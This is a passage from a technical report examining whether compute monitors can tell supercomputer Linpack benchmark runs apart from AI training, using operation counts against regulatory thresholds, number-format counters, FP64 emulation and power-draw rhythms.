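For Aurora, whose n is known, the 16-bit method gives almost exactly the correct value. The other estimates are less certain, since an operator may pick a smaller matrix to save time, or may not have filled the memory in the HPL run. LineShine stands out because its matrix is very large and mixed precision makes it only 3.6 times as fast. Its HPL-MxP run could have been bigger than Aurora's, despite the lower score.

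### Which compute thresholds a run can cross

Several laws and guidelines use the number of operations in training as a rough measure of a model's likely capability. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives two thresholds used in the European Union. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. This criterion is indicative and has exceptions, and the guidelines are not legally binding. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have capabilities matching the most advanced models, which brings extra duties such as risk assessment and incident reporting. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2026 as the date enforcement began.

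The U.S. executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025 set its main reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 53, a frontier AI law signed in September 2025, uses the same number.

| Threshold (operations) | Where it appears | Time at Aurora's HPL-MxP speed | Memory for a single 16-bit run of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Early proposal for the EU guidelines | 14 minutes | 1.2 petabytes |
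| 10²³ | Final EU guidelines | 2.4 hours | 5.6 petabytes |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | 9.9 days | 122 petabytes |
| 10²⁶ | US executive order (revoked), California's SB 53 | 99 days | 565 petabytes |

Aurora's HPL-MxP run exceeded 10²³ operations by 28%. To reach 10²⁵ in one run, it would have needed 18 times as much memory, and to reach 10²⁶, 85 times as much. Aurora could also reach 10²⁵ in total by repeating the benchmark, but that would take about 78 full runs. A single run can therefore cross 10²³, the lowest threshold in use, but only on one of the very largest machines. No machine now on the list could come close to the other two thresholds, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, in one run.

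The lowest threshold could have caught more benchmark runs. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that the working paper had proposed setting it at 10²² operations. Four machines exceeded that number with ordinary 64-bit HPL: LineShine, Aurora, Frontier and El Capitan, the last two by only one or two percent.

Crossing a threshold would not put any legal duty on the benchmark's operator, since these rules apply to models and a benchmark run does not produce one. The operation count still matters to a monitor that uses it to decide which jobs to examine, and the monitor may overestimate it. A cloud provider that knows only how many accelerators a customer used, and for how long, has to assume a speed. Aurora's 64-bit HPL run lasted 4.4 hours on 9,234 nodes, and the same number of nodes had reached 10.6 exaflop/s in the lower-precision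 HPL-MxP. A provider that assumed the HPL-MxP speed would estimate 1.7 × 10²³ operations for the HPL run, which is over ten times the true figure and above the EU's 10²³ threshold.

### Three training runs for comparison

The size of a training run follows from the arithmetic of a training step. For each token (a word or part of a word), the forward pass uses each weight in about one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes twice as much work, so training takes about six operations per weight per token:

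training work ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

By this rule, training a model with one billion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens takes 10²³ operations. That fits the European Commission's remark that the threshold is typical of one-billion-parameter models trained on large datasets.

Some developers have published enough about their training runs for a direct comparison. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, trained the three-billion-weight SmolLM3 on about 11 trillion tokens in 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2024. That model uses 37 billion of its weights for each token, and only those count in the formula. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, also from 2024, has 405 billion weights.

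| Run | Accelerators | Duration | Accelerator-hours | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, HPL-MxP | 57,000 | 3.1 hours | 174,000 | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| SmolLM3 | 384 | 24 days | 221,000 | 2 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek-V3, main training stage | 2,048 | about 54 days | 2.7 million | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | up to 16,384 | at least 78 days | 30.8 million | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

Aurora's benchmark run and SmolLM3's training run are close in both operations and accelerator-hours, so a monitor that looked only at those totals could not tell them apart. But Aurora used almost 150 times as many chips and finished in less than a hundredth of the time. Training the two larger models took 26 and about 300 times as many operations as Aurora's run. At the rated 700 watts for each of Meta's GPUs, training Llama 3.1 405B would have used about 21,600 MWh for the GPUs alone, more than 100 times as much as LineShine's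 whole HPL run.

A monitor that flagged only jobs lasting more than a day would ignore every benchmark run in these tables, including the 14-hour run on CEA-HF and the LineShine run, estimated at 10 hours. It would still catch all three training runs.

### Short training jobs

Such a cut-off would miss much fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, usually on much less data. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on one billion tokens takes 6 × 70 billion × 1 billion = 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations. On 64 GPUs that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second, the job takes about 4.6 hours, nearly the same as an HPL run on LineShine or Aurora. The number of chips would still distinguish this job from a full-system run on either machine.

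On smaller clusters, even the size of the job may not distinguish a Linpack run from training. The five-minute HPL run on DeepL's Mercury took 6.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, about as many as fine-tuning a model of eight billion weights on 130 million tokens, which a company could plausibly do on the same machine in the same afternoon.

How much this overlap matters depends on the rule the monitor enforces. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which no single benchmark run approaches. A monitor enforcing this rule can ignore jobs that last a few hours, but one that has to find every training job, however small, cannot use duration to rule out a benchmark.

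Many proposed detectors do not consider a job's full length. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier labels 30-second windows, and Aurora's HPL-MxP run contains about 366 of them. If the classifier mistakes the steady part of the factorization for training, it could produce hundreds of false positives before the run ends and its short duration becomes apparent.

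## Does the number format still tell the two apart?

A monitor could use a job's number format to distinguish a benchmark run from AI training within seconds, long before the run's short duration becomes apparent. This works for ordinary HPL, since AI training hardly ever uses 64-bit arithmetic, but not for HPL-MxP, which uses the same 16-bit formats as training. NVIDIA also offers a version of ordinary HPL that does most of its work on 8-bit units, so even the 64-bit benchmark can look like a low-precision job.

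### The formats and the old rule of thumb

A floating-point number works like scientific notation. Some bits hold the significant digits, and others hold the exponent, which sets the number's size. Shorter formats have fewer digits, a smaller range, or both.

| Format | Bits | Significant digits | Largest value | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 64 | about 16 | about 10³⁰⁸ | Scientific simulation, ordinary HPL |
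| FP32 | 32 | about 7 | about 10³⁸ | Some simulation; running totals in AI training |
| BF16 | 16 | 2 or 3 | about 10³⁸ | AI training |
| FP16 | 16 | about 3 | 65,504 | AI training and inference |
| FP8 | 8 | about 1 | 448 or 57,344, depending on the version | Recent AI training, inference |
| INT8 | 8 | whole numbers only | 127 | Inference |

Tensor units commonly multiply numbers in a short format and add the products in 32 bits. They need the extra bits because each entry of a large matrix product is a sum of thousands of terms, and in a short format, rounding would soon discard the small ones as the total grows. In BF16, for example, 256 + 1 rounds to 256.

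The old rule of thumb was that science runs on 64-bit units and AI on low-precision tensor units. Bronson Messer, director of science at the Oak Ridge computing center that ran Summit, told OLCF (2021) that 64-bit speed was the key to a supercomputer's usefulness for science. But he added that scientific codes don't need that precision for every operation, and many could gain from the GPUs' faster, lower-precision formats.

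### Which counters would show it

A monitor can apply the rule if the chip records its activity by format. NVIDIA's data-center monitoring tool, DCGM, can report how much of the time a GPU's 64-bit, 32-bit, 16-bit and tensor circuits are busy. Heavy 64-bit activity suggests simulation or ordinary HPL, while heavy tensor activity with almost no 64-bit work suggests AI.

The tensor reading isn't enough by itself. According to The Next Platform's *Sizing Up Compute Engines For HPC Work At 64-Bit Precision*, the tensor units on NVIDIA's A100 and H100 chips can also multiply 64-bit numbers, at twice the speed of the ordinary circuits. Ordinary HPL therefore keeps these units busy too. The monitor needs a counter that separates the tensor units' 64-bit work from their other work. Rahman and Tajdari's nine readings don't include one, so their detector cannot measure the number format directly.

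### Why HPL-MxP breaks the rule

In Dongarra and Luszczek's example of how to divide the work, the updates to the trailing matrix use 16-bit inputs and 32-bit totals, and only the refinement needs 64-bit arithmetic. Since the updates are nearly all of the work, a chip's counters should show almost only 16-bit tensor activity with 32-bit totals, as they would during a typical training run.

The 64-bit refinement might never show up on the accelerators, since the CPUs often do it. NVIDIA's version of HPL-MxP keeps the 64-bit matrix in CPU memory by default, and one of its settings controls how many rows each CPU thread handles in the 64-bit matrix–vector products. A monitor that also read CPU counters could pick up a burst of 64-bit arithmetic that training would not normally produce, but only when the run was nearly over.

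### 8-bit and 4-bit versions

NVIDIA's HPL-MxP runs its factorization in FP16 by default but can also use FP8. Version 25.09 added a 4-bit format, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*.

*SC'25 recap* (Lockwood, 2025) reports that AIST, a Japanese research institute, submitted both a 16-bit and an 8-bit result for its ABCI 3.0 supercomputer, which then held both sixth and tenth place in the mixed-precision Linpack rankings. The rules now require at least 16 bits, but an operator who runs the benchmark privately to test new hardware doesn't have to follow them, so a monitor could still encounter an 8-bit run. Developers also train large models in FP8, an 8-bit format, so a detector that treated heavy FP8 use as proof of AI training would misclassify these runs.

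### How low-precision units can do 64-bit multiplication

Ordinary HPL can also run on low-precision units through the Ozaki scheme, which splits each long number into short pieces, multiplies the pieces and adds up the results. Ozaki and colleagues proposed the scheme in 2012, and other researchers later adapted it to 8-bit integers (Mukunoki, 2025, *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic*).

Suppose a chip can multiply only two-digit whole numbers, and we want to multiply the row (1234, 2015) by the column (5678, 3142), which gives one entry of a matrix product. The exact answer is 1234 × 5678 + 2015 × 3142 = 13,337,782. Rounding every number to two significant digits gives 1200 × 5700 + 2000 × 3100 = 13,040,000, which is 2.2% too low. Splitting each number into its first two and last two digits avoids the error:

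| Pieces | Sum of products | Multiply by | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First × first | 12 × 56 + 20 × 31 = 1,292 | 10,000 | 12,920,000 |
| First × last | 12 × 78 + 20 × 42 = 1,776 | 100 | 177,600 |
| Last × first | 34 × 56 + 15 × 31 = 2,369 | 100 | 236,900 |
| Last × last | 34 × 78 + 15 × 42 = 3,282 | 1 | 3,282 |
| Total | | | 13,337,782 |

For whole matrices, each of the first four rows becomes a separate matrix multiplication with small numbers, which is what tensor units do best. Leaving out the fourth would change the answer by only 0.025%.

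According to NVIDIA's documentation for ordinary HPL, 64-bit accuracy requires seven eight-bit pieces. An FP64 number has 53 significant bits plus a sign, and 54 ÷ 8 = 6.75, which rounds up to seven. Multiplying every piece of one matrix by every piece of the other would take 7 × 7 = 49 matrix multiplications, but leaving out the least significant combinations reduces this to 28.

A newer variant, Ozaki-II, works with remainders instead of pieces. For example, 8 × 12 = 96, and dividing 96 by 3, 5 and 7 leaves remainders of 0, 1 and 5. No other whole number from 0 to 104 leaves the same three. The chip can find these remainders from the remainders of 8 and 12, without computing the full product. NVIDIA's version uses 15 divisors by default, so it needs 15 matrix multiplications instead of 28.

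Entries in real matrices can differ greatly in size. The code first scales the entries in each row or column to a common exponent, so an entry much smaller than its neighbours loses some of its digits unless the code adds more pieces.

Emulating FP64 saves time only if the short format is much faster. *Performance and Numerical Aspects of Decompositional Factorizations with FP64 Floating-Point Emulation* (2025) reports that INT8 is about 30 times as fast as FP64 on NVIDIA's Hopper chips, the generation of the H100, and over 100 times as fast on their successor, Blackwell. Because emulation replaces one multiplication with 28, the largest possible speedup on Hopper is about 30 ÷ 28 = 1.1 times, which the splitting and adding would probably cancel out. On Blackwell, it is more than 3.5 times. NVIDIA's HPL supports emulation only on Blackwell, and the user has to switch it on.

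### What chipmakers are doing with 64-bit hardware

That gap has widened partly because NVIDIA has cut the 64-bit speed of its chips. An H100's tensor units can reach about 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second (67 teraflop/s). *Accurate Matrix Multiplication with Low- and Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiply-Add Units* (Mikaitis, 2025) gives about 40 teraflop/s for Blackwell. Dataconomy reports 33 for Rubin, the next generation, or up to 200 with emulation.

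According to SemiAnalysis, NVIDIA removed most of the 64-bit tensor circuits from the B300, a version of Blackwell, to make room for 4-bit ones. It also removed most of the INT8 circuits, which the usual form of emulation relies on. Mukunoki shows that the Ozaki scheme can use FP8 units instead. Emulation on FP8 units would be worse for a monitor, because FP8 is a training format and INT8 mostly isn't.

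AMD, by contrast, advertises 288 teraflop/s of 64-bit hardware speed for its MI430X, 8.7 times the figure it gives for Rubin. Scientific users of such a chip would have less reason to switch to emulation, so their jobs' 64-bit activity should remain easy to recognize.

On NVIDIA chips, emulation could spread well beyond Linpack. NVIDIA has added it to cuBLAS, the matrix library that many scientific programs call. In a 2025 talk, Bayraktar listed materials science, molecular dynamics and computational chemistry among the fields where NVIDIA was testing it. Bayraktar (2025) also described a 32-bit version that is already available. It splits each FP32 number into three BF16 pieces and does nine multiplications in BF16, the usual training format.

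### Whether emulated results count

The TOP500 list doesn't accept emulated results. Its call for participation requires about (2/3)n³ double-precision operations and excludes methods that "emulate floating-point arithmetic in software using integer arithmetic". The stated reason is to keep results comparable across machines. Only integer arithmetic is mentioned, but emulation using FP8 would probably be excluded too, since its multiplications are not double-precision operations.

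Lockwood argues that this rule makes little sense on current hardware, because the Ozaki scheme can give the same answer to the same accuracy much faster than 64-bit circuits. Dan Ernst, who directs supercomputing products at NVIDIA, likewise says that emulation matches or beats the accuracy of the tensor hardware. Ernst also told reporters that emulation is not new, since programmers emulated floating-point arithmetic in the 1950s, before computers had circuits for it (TechBriefly, 2026).

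Nicholas Malaya, a fellow at AMD, doubts that good benchmark results will carry over to physical simulations, where small errors can propagate until the calculation fails. Both companies have a commercial interest in the question, and the disagreement is partly about which kind of program to test. Linpack is a favourable case because its matrix is random and the entries don't vary wildly in size. Even so, the study of emulated factorizations found that emulation has numerical problems in dense linear solvers that standard floating-point formats don't have.

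Lockwood's case seems strong for HPL itself, which already has an accuracy test that an emulated run would have to pass. But a list that mixed native and emulated results would no longer compare machines on the same operations, and the organizers have so far chosen to keep results comparable. That may change, as the list is passing from its founders to a group within the Association for Computing Machinery, and Lockwood hopes the change will bring new ways of ranking machines.

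TOP500 rules currently require HPL runs to use native 64-bit arithmetic, so a monitor should be able to use format counters to distinguish a valid entry from training. But an operator testing a new Blackwell cluster, with no plan to submit the result, could emulate 64-bit arithmetic with lower-precision operations, in which case the counters might not rule out training.

### A benchmark run on chips built for AI

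On some AI chips, the 64-bit test cannot rule out training for any job. Xue and colleagues ran HPL-MxP on three generations of Huawei's Ascend 910 AI chip. They list the chip's 16-bit and 32-bit speeds but no 64-bit speed, and their code left all the 64-bit work to the host CPUs. Speed rose roughly in line with the number of nodes on the clusters they tested, and the newest chip, the 910C, was the fastest.

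They also adapted other scientific work to the same chips, including a simulation of quantum circuits and a method that performs 32-bit matrix multiplication using low-precision operations. A monitor that treated missing 64-bit activity as a sign of AI would misclassify all of these jobs. The chips are well suited to dense low-precision work, whatever its purpose. In a separate test, one 910C die (half of the two-die chip) multiplied FP16 matrices at 324 teraflop/s, or 85.5% of its theoretical peak.

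### What the speed ratios add

Dividing a machine's HPL-MxP speed by its HPL speed roughly shows how strongly its hardware favours short number formats. The June 2026 figures come from the TOP500 announcement carried by IT-Online. The ABCI 3.0 ratio uses the June 2025 speeds in AIST's *ABCI 3.0*.

| Machine | Main processors | HPL-MxP speed ÷ HPL speed |
|---|---|---|
| LineShine | CPUs only | 3.6 |
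| Frontier | AMD GPUs | 8.4 |
| El Capitan | AMD combined CPU–GPU chips | 9.2 |
| Aurora | Intel GPUs | 11.5 |
| ABCI 3.0 | NVIDIA H200 GPUs | 16.3 |
| CHIE-4 | NVIDIA B200 GPUs | 24.4 |

TOP500 attributes LineShine's modest ratio to its CPU-only design. *ISC'26 recap* (Lockwood, 2026) describes the machine as built for 64-bit work first, with hardware for 16-bit arithmetic but none for 8-bit. Four 16-bit numbers fit in the space of one 64-bit number, so shorter numbers alone should give a gain of about four. Aurora gains almost three times that because its GPUs have matrix circuits that are especially fast in short formats. The ratio also depends on the benchmarks themselves, since HPL-MxP avoids the row swaps that slow HPL down.

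The machines with high ratios are the ones where a monitor would most expect to find training. SoftBank (2025) calls CHIE-4 an AI computing platform and presents its HPL-MxP result as first place in Japan for AI computing performance. An HPL-MxP run there uses the same chips and number formats as the machine's everyday work. A monitor would have less reason to suspect training on LineShine.

### How much the format is worth as evidence

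The value of a reading depends on how much more often one kind of job produces it than the other. Suppose, with invented rates, that a counter shows mostly 64-bit arithmetic in 95% of time windows from native HPL and 0.1% of those from training. That reading would be 950 times as common in HPL windows as in training windows, enough to outweigh almost any initial suspicion that the job was training. A reading of mostly 16-bit tensor work might appear in 95% of windows from both HPL-MxP and training, so it would not help separate them.

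| Workload | Most of the accelerators' arithmetic | 64-bit work on the accelerators | Value of the format as evidence against training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native HPL | FP64 | High for most of the run | Strong |
| HPL-MxP | FP16 or BF16, with FP32 totals | Little or none | Weak |
| HPL emulated with integers | INT8 | Low | Weak to moderate |
| HPL emulated with FP8 | FP8 | Low | Weak |
| AI training | BF16, FP16 or FP8, with FP32 totals | Little or none | (for comparison) |

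The number format is slightly more useful for identifying HPL runs that use integer emulation, because developers use INT8 mainly for inference. A detector might therefore misclassify such a run as AI without labeling it as training.

Emulated HPL may also be recognizable by the native 64-bit arithmetic that remains. NVIDIA's setting replaces only the matrix multiplications, so factorizing the panels should still use some 64-bit arithmetic at every step. To detect this, a monitor would have to look for small, repeated amounts of 64-bit activity and not just check which format accounts for most of the arithmetic.

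## How does the power draw of the two differ over time?

Chips running Linpack draw nearly steady, high power for most of the run. In a large training run, thousands of chips usually swing between high and low power together, about every second or every few seconds. Taking several power readings a second could often be enough to distinguish a benchmark run from training. But many power logs are too slow to record the swings, and smoothing equipment can remove them, leaving a high, flat curve much like Linpack's.

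### The benchmark's plateau

McDaniel, Jantz and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes*, recorded the power of single Frontier nodes running HPL and HPL-MxP. Both traces begin with a short stage while the code sets up the matrix, followed by a long plateau and a brief tail. The four GPUs drew most of the power, while the CPU, memory and network cards added a fairly constant amount. The GPUs drew about as much power on the HPL-MxP plateau as on the HPL plateau, but the HPL-MxP plateau was much shorter.

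These runs were very small. HPL-MxP used an average of 38.5 kilojoules per node, enough to keep four GPUs at their 560-watt limits for only 17 seconds. Each run also used only one node, so it never had to wait for data from other nodes.

The power limit explains why the two plateaus are about equally high. During HPL, the GPUs ran at an average of 1,240 MHz instead of their maximum of 1,700 MHz, because a faster clock would have taken them over their 560-watt limit. When a chip has enough work to reach its limit, its clock speed adjusts to keep power at that level, so a power reading is a poor guide to the number format.

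NVIDIA chips behave similarly. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports an HPL run on a node with four H100 GPUs. Each GPU drew about 695 watts while solving the system, just under its 700-watt limit, compared with 72.5 watts when idle.

For a whole machine, the best figures come from Brewer, Wojda and colleagues (2024), in *A Digital Twin Framework for Liquid-cooled Supercomputers as Demonstrated at Exascale*. They built a computer model of Frontier and its cooling system and checked it against the real machine's readings:

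| State of Frontier | Nodes | Measured power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 9,472 | 7.4 |
| Main phase of HPL | 9,216 | 21.3 |
| Peak | 9,472 | 27.4 |

Reproducing the HPL figure required setting the model's GPUs to 79% utilization. The GPUs in a full-system run therefore seem to spend part of their time waiting, unlike those in the single-node tests.

A plateau of 21.3 megawatts would not stand out on Frontier for its height alone. The machine's daily average power ranged from 10.2 to 23.0 megawatts over 183 days, so on some days the ordinary mix of jobs drew more than HPL does.

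There seems to be no published power trace of a full-system HPL-MxP run. Brewer and colleagues show a curve for OpenMxP, a mixed-precision Linpack code, but their model generated it. The single-node results suggest that a measured curve would plateau at about the same power as HPL's.

The plateau isn't always smooth, either. *Automated service monitoring in the deployment of ARCHER2* (2023) describes HPL runs on 4,000 to 5,000 nodes of a British supercomputer in which power dropped suddenly and briefly. The operators tested the nodes one by one and found some that consistently performed badly. Later runs had fewer drops. Goto and colleagues warn that brief network faults can also stall a run on Aurora. A monitor could mistake such a dip for the pause when a training run saves a checkpoint.

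### Why throughput is only a rough guide to power

Aurora's published curve for HPL-MxP shows operations per second, not watts. The rate rises during warm-up, plateaus, then gradually declines. Power should follow a similar course but decline less steeply, because a chip still draws power while waiting.

A simple estimate treats a GPU as drawing either its maximum or its idle power:

average power = idle power + busy share × (maximum power − idle power)

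Brewer and colleagues give 88 watts idle and 560 watts maximum for Frontier's GPUs. A GPU that computes for 80% of each step would average 88 + 0.8 × 472 = 466 watts. A GPU that computes for half of each step would have half the throughput of one that never waits but still average 324 watts, or 58% of the maximum. The actual drop in power may be smaller, since a GPU briefly waiting for data may not fall all the way to idle power.

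### The refinement phase and the final drop

When the factorization ends and the CPUs take over for refinement, GPU power should fall sharply. The length of this phase varies a great deal. *SAKURAONE* (2026) reports an HPL-MxP run on 768 H100 GPUs with n = 2,989,056, giving one speed for the whole run and another for the factorization alone. Dividing the standard operation count by each speed gives the two durations:

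whole run = 1.78 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (339.86 × 10¹⁵ per second) ≈ 52 seconds

factorization = 1.78 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (539.19 × 10¹⁵ per second) ≈ 33 seconds

Refinement presumably took most of the remaining 19 seconds, which made up 37% of the run. A power trace of this run might therefore show a high plateau followed by a lower one more than half as long. In a run as large as Aurora's, the lower plateau should take up a much smaller share of the run time.

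After refinement, the machine returns to idle unless another job is waiting. On Frontier, the whole drop from the HPL plateau to idle would be about 14 megawatts.

### How long each step lasts

The factorization has a rhythm of its own, since each step ends with an update of the trailing matrix. If the machine runs at a constant speed R, an update of a matrix with side m takes

step time ≈ 2·m²·N_B ÷ R

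where N_B is the block size. For the first step on Aurora, this gives

2 × (5.769 × 10⁷)² × 1,536 ÷ (11.64 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 0.88 seconds

The steps then get shorter as the matrix shrinks. After a fraction f of the run, the side is (1 − f)^(1/3) of its original length, and the step time depends on the square of the side, so

step time = first step time × (1 − f)^(2/3)

Halfway through the run, a step takes 0.63 times as long as the first. When the side has halved, with an eighth of the run left, it takes a quarter as long. The same calculation works for other runs:

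| Run | Number of steps | First step | Halfway through the run | When the side has halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, HPL-MxP | 37,561 | 0.88 s | 0.55 s | 0.22 s |
| Aurora, HPL | 74,932 | 0.63 s | 0.40 s | 0.16 s |
| SAKURAONE, HPL-MxP (factorization only) | 730 | 0.14 s | 0.09 s | 0.03 s |

These are estimates, because the speed is not constant. Aurora ran faster than its average on the plateau and slower near the end, so its first steps probably took a little less than 0.88 seconds and its last ones longer than the formula gives.

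A training step of fixed size, by contrast, keeps roughly the same length, though it can vary. Kimpson and colleagues cite reports that overheating GPUs, busy CPUs and congested links can slow training by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours, and that temperature changes shift its speed by 1–2% over a day. These changes go in both directions, whereas Linpack's steps keep getting shorter.

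### Could a detector mistake Linpack's steps for training steps?

To detect training, Kimpson and colleagues search for rhythms between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. Aurora's HPL-MxP run starts at about 1.14 steps a second and passes 1.7 after roughly 83 minutes, so its step rate would be within that range for almost half the run. SAKURAONE's run starts at more than seven steps a second and would be outside the range throughout.

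A rhythm triggers the detector only if it appears in the power draw. In the simulated training runs, power falls by about 30% of its peak during each communication phase. Linpack codes use look-ahead to avoid such gaps, preparing the next panel while the GPUs are still updating the matrix. If this works perfectly, the updates run without a pause and the GPUs stay at their limit.

The gaps should widen late in the run, when the updates become too short to cover the communication. But the steps are also faster by then. Aurora would run about 4.6 steps a second by the time the side of the remaining matrix had halved, well above the search range. A well-tuned run might therefore avoid a false alarm early on because its steps don't show in the power draw, and later because they are too fast.

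The 79% GPU utilization on Frontier suggests that the GPUs wait for a noticeable share of the time even in the main phase of ordinary HPL. HPL-MxP avoids the row swaps that cause some of this waiting, but its updates are much faster, so there is less time to hide the remaining delays. Only a power trace from a large run, with at least several readings a second, could settle how visible the steps are.

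If the steps are visible, their changing rate would not prevent a false alarm in a short window. Over the first five minutes of Aurora's run, the step rate rises by only about 2%, and Kimpson and colleagues designed their detector to follow a varying rhythm because the rhythm of real training varies. Over the first hour, the rate would rise by about 30%, from 1.14 to 1.48 steps a second. A monitor could check whether a suspicious rhythm speeds up steadily along the curve given by the formula, which training would be unlikely to do by chance.

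### Power swings in training

Uptime Institute's *Electrical considerations with large AI compute* (2025) distinguishes AI training from other supercomputing mainly by how its power draw changes over time. Servers in a training cluster change their power draw almost in unison, so the changes add up, whereas in most data centers thousands of servers change theirs at different times and the total stays fairly steady.

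Power draw during training can swing by nearly as much as the hardware allows. *EasyRider* (2026) describes an H100's power falling by about 80% within milliseconds when training pauses to communicate. According to *Trace Replay Simulation of MIT SuperCloud for Studying Optimal Sustainability Policies* (2025), training a language model on Frontier can cause swings of about 20 megawatts in milliseconds. That is the machine's entire range from idle to peak power, so it is probably close to the worst case. During the main phase of HPL, Frontier's power draw stays at around 21 megawatts.

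Estimates of the period of the power swings vary with the model, the batch size and the hardware. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measured periods from one second to tens of seconds. It also calculates how large the swings could become. If an H100 drops from 700 watts to 100 and the power supplies are 90% efficient, the draw from the grid changes by 600 ÷ 0.9 = 667 watts per GPU, or 66.7 megawatts for 100,000 GPUs in step.

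*Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that a year of grid measurements by Dominion, an American electricity company, contained a training rhythm of about 0.40 cycles a second, or one every 2.5 seconds. People at first mistook it for a grid stability problem. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) cites other monitoring reports that link AI data centers to oscillations near one cycle a second, which is close to the rate of Aurora's early Linpack steps.

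*Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) notes that the power draw of training may also fluctuate 5 to 30 times a second during the high part of each slow cycle. The later steps of a Linpack run can also repeat at these rates, so a fast ripple alone would not identify either workload. The slow cycle would be better evidence of training.

Vercellino and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They measured training on the same type of node as their HPL run, whose power draw was flat, and took readings every 0.1 seconds. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, a language model, on 2 to 16 nodes. Power rose over about three minutes as the job loaded the model and data, then fluctuated rapidly as the GPUs alternated between computing and exchanging data, with occasional longer lulls. The fluctuations grew in proportion to the number of nodes. When they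 trained Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on 16 nodes, total power varied between about 12 and 48 kilowatts. The largest changes came when the job paused training to generate test images, so they were much slower than the training steps.

Checkpoints add further dips, because all the GPUs may wait while the job saves its state. *Reshaping Checkpoint-Induced Power Variations Through Inference Workload Scheduling* (2026) uses drops of 1 to 3 megawatts in its simulations of a data center with its own power supply. A restart after a failure should leave a longer gap, followed by another loading phase. A Linpack run normally has no such dips or gaps, except for accidental dips of the kind ARCHER2's operators found.

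### When training looks flat

Some training produces no obvious power swings even without smoothing. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) reports that, on servers with eight H100 GPUs, power draw followed a square wave with regular troughs for deep networks but stayed high without interruption for shallow image-recognition networks. A monitor that classified every flat curve as a benchmark would miss these training jobs.

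The height of the power curve does not reliably distinguish training from Linpack either. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, trained an image classifier and a language model on such a server and measured a maximum draw of about 8.4 kilowatts, 18% below its rated 10.2 kilowatts. Linpack would probably draw more, since it keeps H100s within 1% of their power limit. But the operator can lower that limit. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, found that a Meta data center with 83,000 GPUs could do the most training within its power supply by running each GPU at about 80% of its maximum power. Linpack would also plateau at a lower level under the same limit.

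Large AI developers also have good reasons to remove the swings. The electricity grid has to balance supply and demand constantly, and a load that jumps by tens of megawatts every second makes that difficult. There are several ways to smooth the load, and they affect different meters:

| Method | Readings from the training chips | Readings from the building's supply |
|---|---|---|
| Energy storage or other hardware in the rack | Swings remain | Nearly flat |
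| Other jobs that fill the dips | Swings remain | Flatter |
| Software that evens out the chips' own power | Nearly flat | Nearly flat |

*EasyRider* is an example of the first method. When the rack's power drops by 80%, its draw from the grid falls over tens of seconds. Suppose the hardware acts as a simple filter with a time constant of 10 seconds, so that most of a sudden drop has passed through after 40 seconds. Such a filter would reduce a once-a-second swing to about 1.6% of its original size. An 80% swing would become a ripple of little more than 1%, which other loads could easily mask at a building meter.

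*Reshaping Checkpoint-Induced Power Variations Through Inference Workload Scheduling* describes the second method, which is to start inference jobs just as a checkpoint begins. In simulation, this reduced the largest disturbance to the local grid's frequency by 42–62%. Software that evened out the chips' own power would affect more meters. Because software can't store energy, it would have to raise the chips' power in the low phases or lower it in the high ones, which would flatten the chip readings as well.

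Smoothing makes rhythm a less reliable sign of training. Kimpson and colleagues detected at least 96% of simulated training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate, but their main results assume that the power supplies and any energy storage pass the pattern on unchanged. If the power draw of most large training runs becomes flat at the building's supply, a verifier would have to treat any long stretch of high, steady power as possible training. A Linpack plateau would fit that description better than it fits the rhythm of unsmoothed training.

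### How fast a meter has to be

A meter needs more than two readings per cycle to record a repeating pattern properly. A meter that takes one reading a second can therefore resolve only cycles longer than two seconds, and all of Aurora's Linpack steps and many training steps are too short for that.

Infrequent readings can also create a false pattern. Suppose power dips briefly every 0.88 seconds, as it might early in Aurora's run, and the meter takes an instantaneous reading every second. Each reading falls 0.12 seconds later in the cycle than the one before. After about seven readings, the meter is sampling near the same point in the cycle again, so the log shows a false wave with a period of about seven seconds. A training run with 0.88-second steps would produce a wave with the same period.

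To follow Aurora's steps until the matrix side has halved, a meter would need to take more than nine readings a second. Kimpson and colleagues found that two readings a second were enough for simulated training, but only if each reading averaged over no more than half a second. Longer averages erase the pattern, and a meter that averaged over exactly one cycle would give the same reading every time.

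Many chip sensors also smooth their readings before anyone collects them. McDaniel and colleagues tested this by making GPUs alternate between one second of full work and one second of rest. On Frontier's GPUs, the standard power reading never reached the true high or low because it takes a few seconds to reflect a change. These GPUs also keep a running total of the energy they have used, updated every millisecond. Dividing the increase in that total by the elapsed time gave a power measurement that reliably showed changes lasting only a few milliseconds.

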